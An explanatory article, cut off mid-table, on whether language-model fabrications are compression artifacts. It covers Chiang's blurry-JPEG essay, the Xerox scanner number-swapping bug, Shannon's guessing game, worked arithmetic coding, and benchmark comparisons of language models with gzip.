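# Lossy compression as an explanation of language model errors

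## The claim that language models are lossy compressors

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce statements that are fluent, specific and false. A model may give an exact but wrong date for an event, or cite a court case that does not exist. Most writers call this hallucination, though "fabrication" is a plainer word, since the model perceives nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current techniques can reduce how often this happens, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

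A popular explanation for language model errors is that training works like lossy compression. On this view, training packs a huge body of text into a much smaller set of numbers that cannot hold everything, so the model loses fine detail and fills the gaps with something plausible. The best-known version comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG in February 2023.

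Whether lossy compression explains fabrications affects how developers should try to reduce them. If models fabricate details they lacked the capacity to store, the natural remedies are larger models or models that look things up. If models also fabricate about things they have stored, developers may gain more by changing how models answer.

### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spaces and capitals count, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may be three different tokens. To write, the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates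 again.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities, and training sets them. The model predicts the next token in a real text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats across the whole collection of text. If the weights hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it is because that fact helped to predict many sentences, not because anyone entered it by hand.

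Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns only to predict the next token. Commercial developers often keep its scale secret, but the Swiss Apertus project publishes its figures. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project trained its first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 214 for the larger. At four characters per token and one byte per character, the text would fill about 60 terabytes. The larger model, at two bytes per parameter, fills 140 gigabytes, so it is roughly 400 times smaller than its training text. This estimate is rough because four characters per token is a rule of thumb for English. For version 1.5, the project kept the architecture and trained the same models further on text, images and audio,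 using another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant. For Apertus 1.5, this meant training on example responses, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, then training on judgments about which of several responses is better. Post-training also affects when a model declines to answer. A false statement from an assistant may therefore originate in either stage, but the compression explanation is mainly about pretraining.

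### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression shortens data so that a program can rebuild the original exactly. For example, a row of eight white pixels followed by three black ones, WWWWWWWWBBB, can be shortened to "8W3B", where each number counts the pixels of the colour that follows. Anyone who knows this rule can write out the original row. ZIP files and PNG images use more elaborate methods, but they also depend on regularity in the data. Under the pixel-counting rule, a row that changed colour at every pixel would get longer.

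Lossy compression saves more space than lossless compression by giving up exact recovery. The Princeton researcher Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photograph that takes up about 3 megabytes as a JPEG and about 25 as raw pixels. A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and describes each block by a set of numbers, some for its broad shading and some for its fine texture. It then divides each number by a fixed factor and rounds the result, and this rounding causes the loss. If a number is 47 and the factor is 10, the encoder rounds 4.7 to 5 and stores the 5, and the decoder multiplies it back to 50. The numbers 46 and 52 would also come back as 50, so the original can't be recovered from the file. Small numbers round to zero, and the texture they described disappears.

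The designers of JPEG chose to discard colour variations that the eye barely registers, and the designers of MP3 chose to discard sounds beyond the range of hearing and quiet sounds that louder ones mask. Conklin argues that the training objective, rather than an engineer's selection of facts, determines what a language model discards, because the weights keep what helps to predict the next token.

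### A scanner that changed the numbers

Chiang's main example of a compression error is a Xerox WorkCentre that altered numbers on a construction plan when scanning it. David Kriesel, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Bonn, discovered the problem in July 2013. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, he recounts that a small box in each room on the plan gave its floor area. After scanning, some of the boxes held neatly printed figures that were wrong. He noticed only because the scan gave one room about 22 square metres and the plainly much larger room next to it only 14.

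TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* (2013) gives the areas of the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the scan from a WorkCentre 7535, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. A second model, the 7556, made the same error on one run and different errors on two others. One of those labelled two rooms 17.42 and the third 21.11, and the other labelled two rooms 14.13 and the third 17.42. When Kriesel scanned the plan as a TIFF, a pixel-for-pixel format, the numbers were correct.

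The errors came from the way the machines compressed their scans, not from character recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. The machines saved scans in JBIG2, an image format designed to compress scanned text. A JBIG2 encoder cuts the page into small patches and groups the ones that look alike. It stores one patch from each group and uses it in place of every member. If the matching is too loose, a patch reading 17.42 is grouped with one reading 14.13, and both come out as 14.13. The wrong figure was therefore a clear image of a number from elsewhere on the same page.

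JBIG2 also has a lossless mode. The encoder groups patches in the same way, but each time it reuses a representative patch, it also saves an image of the differences from the original, so a decoder can restore every patch exactly. Kriesel concluded that Xerox seemed to have left out this correction step. He added that the fault lay in how the machines encoded their pages, not in the format itself.

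Xerox at first told customers to use the "higher" quality setting, and pointed out that the machines' web interface already carried a warning about character substitution. Kriesel then reproduced the error on that setting. On 12 August the company confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could alter numbers in all compression modes, and it began releasing patches ten days later. Kriesel put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of thousands. According to Xerox (2013), the fault affected scanning to digital files, while copying, printing and traditional fax worked normally, so the many retellings that describe a photocopier are slightly inaccurate.

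### Why a readable wrong number is worse than a blur

A reader who sees a blurred number knows to check the original, but a crisp 14.13 gives no reason to check. Kriesel's discoveries all depended on information outside the altered figure. The relative sizes of the rooms exposed the error on the plan, and the usual ascending order of a cost table exposed an 85 that should have been a 65. An isolated number, such as the dose on a prescription, may have no context that would reveal an error.

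Once people know that a machine sometimes swaps characters, they cannot trust even the correct figures, because they cannot tell from the file which characters are wrong. Kriesel argued that the reused patches therefore had no value as legal evidence, even if a scan contained no errors. In 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archival purposes.

Newer image compressors produce the same kind of error for a different reason. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) used two methods to compress a photograph containing small printed numbers to the same size, about 0.46 bits per pixel. JPEG left the digits hard to read, with visible distortion around them. HiFiC, which rebuilds the image with a neural network trained partly to make the result look good, produced sharp digits but changed 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Google's character-recognition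 software read the same false digits that people did. Both methods discarded a great deal of information, but HiFiC's decoder replaced it with plausible detail. Another neural method in the study tended to destroy text visibly, which Hofer and Böhme consider an advantage because readers won't mistake the damaged text for a number.

### Chiang's comparison

Chiang published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in *The New Yorker* on 9 February 2023, a little over two months after the release of ChatGPT. He retold the Xerox case and then described a thought experiment, which Althouse (2023) excerpts in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. Someone is about to lose access to the internet forever and wants to keep a copy of all its text on a private server that has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression would not shrink the text enough, so this person writes a lossy algorithm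 that finds and stores statistical regularities in the text. With nearly unlimited computing power, the algorithm can find very subtle regularities. The resulting copy fits on the server, but no exact passage can be looked up in it.

Chiang compares ChatGPT to a lossy copy, "a blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". He explains its answers as interpolation, which means estimating what is missing from what lies on either side of the gap. An image program, for example, fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (Mishra, 2023) quotes his example of the equivalent in prose, in which ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. In Chiang's account, ChatGPT treats the lost sock and the Declaration's style as two points and writes the text that would lie between them.

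Chiang then applied the comparison to false answers, in a passage that *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* reproduces. He argued that fabrications are compression artifacts, like the wrong room labels. They look like the rest of the output because the model writes everything in grammatical sentences.

The JPEG in Chiang's title illustrates the loss of information, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's false answers look plausible, since a JPEG that has lost too much looks bad. Chiang acknowledged this difference, writing that the blurriness in ChatGPT's case does not make the picture as a whole look less sharp. He used the scanner to explain the false answers because it fills every gap with a clean patch.

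Chiang also argued that, because it paraphrases, ChatGPT looks like a student who has grasped the material. A lossless version would quote web pages word for word, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. With words, he wrote, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". Philosophers have disputed this part of his argument. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the comparison to compressors but argues that compression may be how a model forms useful internal representations. Resolving this dispute would not settle where false statements come from.

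The programmer Simon Willison called the comparison brilliant when it appeared. Two years later, he described a language model as "a lossy encyclopedia" and advised users to learn to judge which questions need more detail than it holds (Willison, 2025). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected within a week of the essay, in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), that a generative model is not meant to recreate an original.

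### Three claims to test

The comparison of language models to lossy compressors contains at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. People who repeat the comparison usually accept or reject all of them together.

The claim that pretraining compresses its data is about the size of a description. A model that predicts text well makes it possible to encode that text in fewer bits. A model that fits the regularities of 15 trillion tokens into 140 gigabytes looks like a compressor, but its small size matters only if the model helps to reconstruct the text. It would count against the claim if the training text, encoded using the model's predictions, took up no less space than the original once the model's own size was included.

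**The weights keep the gist and lose fine detail.** *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that models retain only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. This is close to Chiang's picture but not identical. A date of birth that appears on a single web page is relevant to predicting that page and to almost nothing else, so whether the weights keep it depends on the model's capacity and how often it trains on that page. It would count against this claim if models could reproduce most of their training text word for word, or if they lost widespread patterns as readily as rare details.

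**Models fabricate where detail was lost.** This part of the claim is meant to explain errors. *Do You Remember?* (2026) presents it as a general law for generative systems, in which the amount of hallucination is proportional to how much the compression discarded and to how much freedom the decompression has in filling the gap. One prediction is that models should fabricate more about rare things than about common ones. The paper also concludes that fact-checking and training on human feedback treat symptoms, because the cause lies in the compression. The claim would be weaker if models often gave false answers about facts that their weights demonstrably hold, or if they often admitted ignorance when detail was missing instead of making a false statement.

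An ordinary JPEG shows why this last claim needs its own evidence. It compresses an image, keeping the gist and losing fine detail, but a number lost this way appears as a smudge.

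## How predicting the next token compresses text

The claim that pretraining compresses its data rests on a result much older than language models. Any method that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it without losing a character, and better predictions give a smaller file. The reverse also holds, under a condition that three computer scientists worked out in October 2026.

### Shannon's guessing game

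Claude Shannon used the telegraph as an example in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Morse code gives E, the most common letter in English, a single dot and rare letters such as Q, X and Z longer sequences, so an average message takes less time to send. Shannon's theory extends this saving to any statistical regularity in a message. He measured information in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

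In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tested how predictable English is by having volunteers guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, telling them the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the volunteer guessed 89 correctly. The mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

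Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. "THE ROOM WAS NOT" became "----ROO------NOT". He imagined a mathematically identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points. The twin could restore the whole passage from the reduced text by keeping a guess wherever there is a dash and replacing it wherever there is a letter.

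In a second version, the volunteer kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five. Replacing each symbol with its number of guesses turned the passage into a row of numbers, most of them 1, which is much easier to shorten than a row of varied letters. From experiments like these, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would need about 4.75 bits.

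### Surprisal and the training loss

Shannon's volunteers only ranked the possible letters, but a language model gives each possible next token a probability, which determines how many bits the token should take. This number is the token's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. A token with a probability of 99 per cent takes about 0.014 bits.

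The surprisal of a whole text is the sum over its tokens:

L(x) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so L(x) is also the surprisal of the whole text. If a model gives a sentence a probability of one in a million, the sentence takes about 20 bits to encode.

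This sum is also what pretraining minimises. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, the cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal per token. Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens gives the length of the text in bits. (Training software usually takes natural logarithms, so its figures need dividing by 0.693 first.)

Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, which is the average surprisal under the source's true probabilities. This limit exists because there are few short codewords. If one message has the codeword 0, no other codeword can begin with 0, or the decoder could not tell where the message ends. That uses up half of all the available codewords, so giving some messages short codewords forces others to have long ones. The best code gives each message a codeword with a length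 close to the message's surprisal.

A model's probabilities M differ from the true probabilities D, and the difference costs extra bits:

average code length = H(D) + KL(D‖M), plus a small overhead

H(D) is the entropy. KL(D‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the number of bits wasted because the model's predictions are imperfect. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by reducing this waste. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the standard way of training language models as a maximum-compression objective.

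### Coding a three-letter message by hand

A code needs a whole number of bits, but surprisals usually aren't whole numbers. Rounding up at every token would waste a lot of space, since a token with a surprisal of 0.014 bits would take up a full bit. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen developed in 1976, avoids this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

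Suppose a model's vocabulary is only the letters A, B and C, and every message has three letters. The message is BAC. The table gives the model's probabilities at each step.

| Known so far | A | B | C | Next letter | Its surprisal | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B | 1.74 bits | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A | 0.74 bits | 0.5 to 0.68 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C | 1.00 bit | 0.59 to 0.68 |

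The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities. A gets the part from 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.8, and C gets 0.8 to 1. The message begins with B, so the encoder keeps 0.5 to 0.8.

The encoder then divides this interval, which is 0.3 wide, using the model's predictions after B. A gets 60 per cent of the width, from 0.5 to 0.68. B gets 0.68 to 0.71, and C gets the rest. The second letter is A, so the encoder keeps 0.5 to 0.68. In the last step, A gets 0.5 to 0.536, B gets 0.536 to 0.59, and C gets 0.59 to 0.68. The last letter is C, so the encoder keeps 0.59 to 0.68.

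The final interval is 0.09 wide, which equals the probability of the message (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5). The message's surprisal is 3.47 bits, the sum of the three surprisals in the table. A likely message ends in a wide interval, and it takes few digits to identify a number inside it.

To get the code, the encoder writes the midpoint of the interval, 0.635, in binary. It rounds the surprisal up to a whole number, adds one, and keeps that many digits after the point, which here is five. The digits stand for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and 0.635 begins 10100. Every number that starts with these five digits lies between 0.625 and 0.65625, which is inside the interval, so whatever follows in the file cannot change the message.

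The code is 1.53 bits longer than the surprisal. This overhead arises once per message, regardless of the message's length. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, the average code length lies between the cross-entropy of the whole message and that figure plus 2 bits. The overhead is negligible for a book, but it cancels the gain for a three-letter message, since five bits are enough to number all 27 possible messages.

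The decoder has the same model and receives 10100, which represents 0.625. Before any letter is decoded, the model again gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The number 0.625 falls in B's part, so the first letter is B. The decoder then uses the model's predictions after B to divide 0.5 to 0.8 as the encoder did. The number falls between 0.5 and 0.68, so the second letter is A. After BA, it falls between 0.59 and 0.68, so the third letter is C. The decoder has recovered BAC exactly, and it stops because every message has three letters. Messages of varying length need an extra symbol that marks the end.

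The decoder does the job of Shannon's twin, so it needs exactly the same model that produced the file. If its model instead gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at the last step, B's part would run from 0.536 to 0.626, and the decoder would wrongly output BAB.

### Language models against gzip

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how well this works with large language models. They used Meta's Llama 2, three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and some very small models they trained on Wikipedia. They compared these with gzip and LZMA2, two general-purpose compressors, and with PNG and FLAC, which are lossless formats for images and audio.

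Each of the three test sets was one gigabyte. The text came from a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, the images were small greyscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, and the audio was speech from audiobooks. The language models accept only text, so the researchers converted each byte of image and sound into a text character. This left over one bit per byte, which they stored separately and counted in the compressed size. The models processed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, with no information carried over from earlier pieces.

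The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original. The standard compressors processed whole files, which they compress more effectively than short pieces.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
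| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Not counting the model's weights, the largest Chinchilla compressed the text to about a quarter of the size that gzip did. When gzip also had to work in pieces of 2,048 bytes, its rate worsened to 48.1 per cent. The image and speech results are more surprising, because Chinchilla had trained on text. (The paper's abstract gives the largest model's rates as 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 for speech, which are lower than the figures in its results table.) The researchers attribute the image and speech results to in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed but the model picks up the pattern of a patch or a sound from the part it has already processed.

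When a model's predictions don't suit the data, compression can make the data larger. The small model, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. No compressor can shrink everything, and none in the study shrank random data.

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on many of the test passages. Some of its advantage over gzip on text could therefore come from memorization.

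### Results on new text

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, reduce this problem by testing models on text that appeared after most of them were trained. They tested 80 pretrained models on 7,000 samples collected in July 2026, in 14 categories that included news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, compressed the text to an average of 6.00 per cent of its original size. It reached 3.16 per cent on C++ code, 7.46 on news and 9.17 on English fiction. These figures are based on ideal code lengths, the sums of the surprisals, and leave out the size of the model's weights. Tan and colleagues could not rule out that some models had been trained on copies of the samples.

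Compressed to 9.17 per cent of its original size, fiction takes about 0.73 bits per byte. A byte of English text is nearly always one character, so this is somewhat below Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Shannon left out capitals and punctuation and his volunteers saw at most 100 letters of context. He expected his estimate to fall if predictions drew on whole paragraphs and chapters.

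Larger models compressed better, but with diminishing returns. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to all 80 models, in which P is the number of parameters in billions:

compressed size (%) = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

Each doubling of P reduces the part that depends on model size by about 18 per cent. The other part, 5.3 per cent, is the level the curve approaches for very large models. It may include text that nobody could predict, but it isn't a measured limit, and Tan and colleagues expect such estimates to change as new models appear.

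*Uncheatable Eval* does not include gzip, but Greene compared gzip with Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026, a year after the models' release. Gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte, and zstd, a newer standard compressor, needed 2.47. Qwen3-14B needed 0.60, which is 7.5 per cent of the original size. Its advantage over gzip was smaller on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language, where it needed 1.87 bits per byte and gzip needed 3.68. The language models can therefore outperform gzip on text they have not seen, by a margin that depends on how predictable the text is.

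### Counting the weights

None of these files can be decompressed without the model, so a fair comparison has to include the model's size. Otherwise, a program could contain the whole text and reproduce it from an almost empty compressed file. The weights and the encoded text together form what information theorists call a two-part code.

The last column of the table includes the size of the model's weights, which Delétang and colleagues counted at two bytes per parameter. The largest Chinchilla's weights added 140 gigabytes to the compressed version of a one-gigabyte text, making the total 140 times the size of the original. The small model's weights took up only about 6 megabytes, and with them included, the total was 17.7 per cent of the original size, still smaller than what gzip and LZMA2 achieved. For any given amount of text, there was a model size beyond which extra parameters took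 up more space than they saved.

The weights stay the same size however much text the model encodes, so with enough text the space saved exceeds the size of the weights. Greene calculated how much text this takes for the smallest Qwen3 model, whose weights take up 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter. The model saves 1.67 bits, or about a fifth of a byte, per byte of text compared with zstd, so it has to encode about 2.88 gigabytes of similar news text to offset the size of its weights.

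Pretraining uses far more text than that, roughly 60 terabytes for Apertus. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the smaller Apertus model compressed new text to 7.25 per cent of its original size. At that rate, its training text would take up about 4.4 terabytes, and the weights would add only 16 gigabytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, which would leave 20 terabytes. This estimate is rough, since the training text contains a different mix of languages and subjects from the test text. But the weights are far too small to make up the difference between the model and gzip, so the claim that pretraining compresses its data holds even when the model's size is counted.

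Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a batch of text using the current model, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in the same way, so their models stay identical, and they move on to the next batch. As Greene points out, the length of the whole file is the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of a short program. That sum is the area under the training loss curve.

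Prequential coding is slow because the receiver has to repeat the entire training run to decompress the file, but it works in practice. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a long-running contest, are variants of the programs CMIX and NNCP. NNCP is a neural network that trains on the text while compressing it.

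### From a compressor back to a predictor

A compressor also contains predictions. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes every lossless compressor as an implicit probability model of its data. For example, compressing a text to 10 bits amounts to assigning it a probability of about 1/1,024.

Delétang and colleagues used this idea to generate text with gzip. They added each possible next character to a text, compressed the result, and measured how much longer the file became. Each extra bit halves a character's probability. Gzip's continuation of a Wikipedia article was gibberish, whereas Chinchilla's continuations were fluent. This is partly because gzip saves space by recognising strings of several characters, and testing one character at a time misses most of those savings.

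*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a general theorem about when the conversion works. The theorem concerns monotone compressors, which preserve order. If one message comes before another in dictionary order, its code must also come before the other's. Arithmetic coding has this property. In the three-letter example, messages that start with A have codes in the lower half of the interval, and those that start with C have codes near the top.

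In the theorem, the excess δ of a predictor or compressor is the average number of bits it uses above the entropy for a whole message. One can turn a next-token predictor with excess δ into a monotone compressor with excess at most δ + 2, and a monotone compressor with excess δ into a predictor with excess at most δ. The computing time for both conversions grows only polynomially with the length of the message.

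The gap of 2 bits is the overhead of arithmetic coding, and it applies to a message of any length. No method could remove it entirely, because a code needs at least one bit to distinguish two messages, even when one of them is almost certain and the entropy is close to zero.

An algorithm can recover the model's probabilities from the codes alone because a monotone compressor preserves dictionary order. Messages with the same beginning are next to each other in that order, so their codes form one unbroken block. The algorithm can find the two ends of the block by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, and the block's width is the probability of that beginning. In the three-letter example, the messages that start with B fill the block from 0.5 to 0.8, and those that start with BA fill 0.5 to 0.68. Dividing the second width, 0.18, by the first, 0.3, gives 0.6, which is the model's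 probability of A after B.

This construction uses the whole message, whereas the one Delétang and colleagues used uses only the next symbol and can add a small error at every step. Mazor and colleagues give the example of random digits in which 0 has a probability of 0.6 and 1 has a probability of 0.4. File lengths come in whole bits, so the one-symbol method can only produce odds such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. The closest match, 2/3 and 1/3, wastes about 0.014 bits per digit, or about 14 bits over a thousand digits.

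For compressors that do not preserve order, the answer depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most experts believe they do, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, one can build a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random coin flips.

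Mazor and colleagues use such a generator to build their counterexample. For example, the generator might expand a 1,000-bit seed into 2,000 bits, and the message would be those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decoder can run the generator again. This reduces 3,000 bits to 1,000, which is the best possible. A next-token predictor has to start with the 2,000 bits, which look like coin flips, and it cannot predict each one with noticeably better than 50 per cent accuracy. It uses almost 1,000 bits more than the compressor, and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the seed. If the seed came first, the predictor could run the generator itself to predict the remaining bits.

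If one-way functions do not exist, even in a weaker form that the paper defines, any efficient compressor can be turned into a predictor that is nearly as good, apart from a small statistical error.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that the missing order explains why earlier attempts to turn compressors into language models did poorly. That may be part of the reason, but their counterexample is an artificial message designed to defeat prediction. It proves that no conversion can work for every compressor, but it doesn't show how much order matters for gzip on ordinary English. Gzip is also a much weaker compressor than a language model, so even a perfect conversion would produce a weak predictor.

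### Nothing is lost in a lossless code

All these results concern lossless coding, so they do not explain any error by themselves. If the model lacks a fact, the compressed file is longer, but the decoded text is the same. Suppose a biography in the training data gives a birthday of 14 March, and the model treats all 365 days as equally likely. Encoding the date then takes about 8.5 bits, compared with almost none if the model had given 14 March a probability close to 1. The decoder recovers the date exactly in both cases.

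Compression rates such as 6 per cent measure only the size of the result, so they also cannot show how much of the text would survive without those bits. Rinberg and colleagues note that size is the only measure lossless methods need, while lossy methods need at least one more, for how much of the original meaning remains.

An assistant that answers a question has the weights but no code to correct its predictions. Delétang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords, which broke off in a sentence about hereditary peers who also hold a life peerage. In the original, such a peer remains a member without having to win an election, but in one of Chinchilla's continuations, the peer loses the hereditary seat. The same model would have reproduced the original sentence if it had been given the code for the passage.

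## What the weights keep when the corrections are thrown away

A lossless code for a text contains a model and the bits that correct the model's predictions. The corrections for a language model's training text would fill terabytes, and nobody stores them. Developers release only the weights, which are therefore a lossy code for that text.

### The two-part code

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write the two-part code as an inequality:

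K(X) ≤ K(M) + L_M(X) + a constant

X is the training text, and K(X) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints X exactly. K(M) is the length of the shortest description of the model, including its architecture and weights. L_M(X) is the length of the text after arithmetic coding with the model's predictions. The constant covers the short program that runs the decoder. No algorithm can compute K(X) in general, but any model gives an upper limit on it, because the model and its corrections together are one way to print the text.

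Information about the text can go into either the model part or the data part. If a phrase occurs a thousand times, the model part can store it once, and each occurrence then takes few bits in the data part. Storing a phrase that occurs only once saves nothing, because the bits move from one part to the other. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call the bits in the model part structural and those in the data part random. They explain the split by the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that makes the total shortest.

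Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images, and estimated how much of the information in each was structural and how much was random. The structural part was a tiny fraction in all three. Web text had the most structure, while over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random. "Random" here means unpredictable with a given amount of computing, so a birth date that a small model fails to learn counts as random, even though it is a fact.

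The weights of the smaller Apertus model make up less than 0.4 per cent of the whole code, by the rough figures in the previous section. Even that figure may overstate how much information the weights contain. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the weights can greatly exceed the information in them, particularly when a large model has trained on little data.

The Xerox scanners made the same omission on a small scale when they kept the representative patches and apparently left out the corrections.

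### Random bits in place of the corrections

An arithmetic decoder uses a number between 0 and 1 to choose among the possible messages. A random number generator can supply that number if no file does.

Suppose the decoder for the three-letter messages in the previous section receives the random number 0.56. The number falls in B's interval, from 0.5 to 0.8, then in BA's and finally in BAB's, so the decoder outputs BAB. The decoder ran exactly as before, even though nobody had encoded a message in the number.

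The message BAC has the interval from 0.59 to 0.68. A number drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 falls there 9 per cent of the time, which is the probability the model gives to BAC. Every message's interval is as wide as its probability, so decoding random numbers drawn this way produces each message as often as the model predicts.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, use this method to generate text with language models. They draw one random number u for a whole response. After each token, they stretch the token's interval back to the full range from 0 to 1:

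new u = (u − ℓ) / p

Here ℓ is the lower end of the chosen token's interval and p is the token's probability. In the example, choosing B turns 0.56 into (0.56 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.2. That falls in A's interval, from 0 to 0.6, and choosing A turns 0.2 into 0.33. After BA, B's interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5, which contains 0.33, so the result is again BAB. The stretching avoids storing the extremely small probability of a long text.

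Ordinary text generation draws a new random number for each token instead of one for the whole response, but any given text has the same probability either way. *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) describes the usual way of drawing one symbol in the same terms. Each symbol gets an interval, and the symbol drawn is the one whose interval contains a randomly chosen point. A language model writing an answer therefore acts as a decoder that receives random bits in place of the corrections. Many programs also raise the probabilities of likely tokens before drawing, or always take the most likely one. These settings change the output, but they can't restore the discarded corrections.

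An arithmetic decoder that uses a language model will turn almost any string of bits into fluent text. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) uses this property to hide messages. The sender decodes the bits of a secret message into ordinary-looking sentences, and a recipient with the same model encodes the sentences to get the bits back. The bits have nothing to do with the subject of the sentences, so fluent text doesn't show that the decoder had the right corrections.

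The quality of the text depends on the compressor's model. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, gave gzip some Shakespeare and looked several characters ahead for continuations that added the least to the compressed size, rather than drawing text at random. The output had speakers' names in capitals on their own lines, followed by phrases such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Gzip has no trained weights and can refer back only to the last 32 kilobytes of text, so it can reproduce the layout of a play but can't write proper English.

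### A birth date drawn from plausible dates

Suppose the sentence "Edda Lorne was born on 14 March 1931", about an invented person, appears once in the training text, and the weights store the usual form of such sentences but nothing about her. Given her name, the model might predict the rest as follows, if each word or number is one token.

| Next token | Probability from the model | Correction needed |
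|---|---|---|
| was | 1/2 | 1.0 bit |
| born | 1/4 | 2.0 bits |
| on | 1/2 | 1.0 bit |
| 14 | 1/31 | 5.0 bits |
| March | 1/12 | 3.6 bits |
| 1931 | 1/60 | 5.9 bits |

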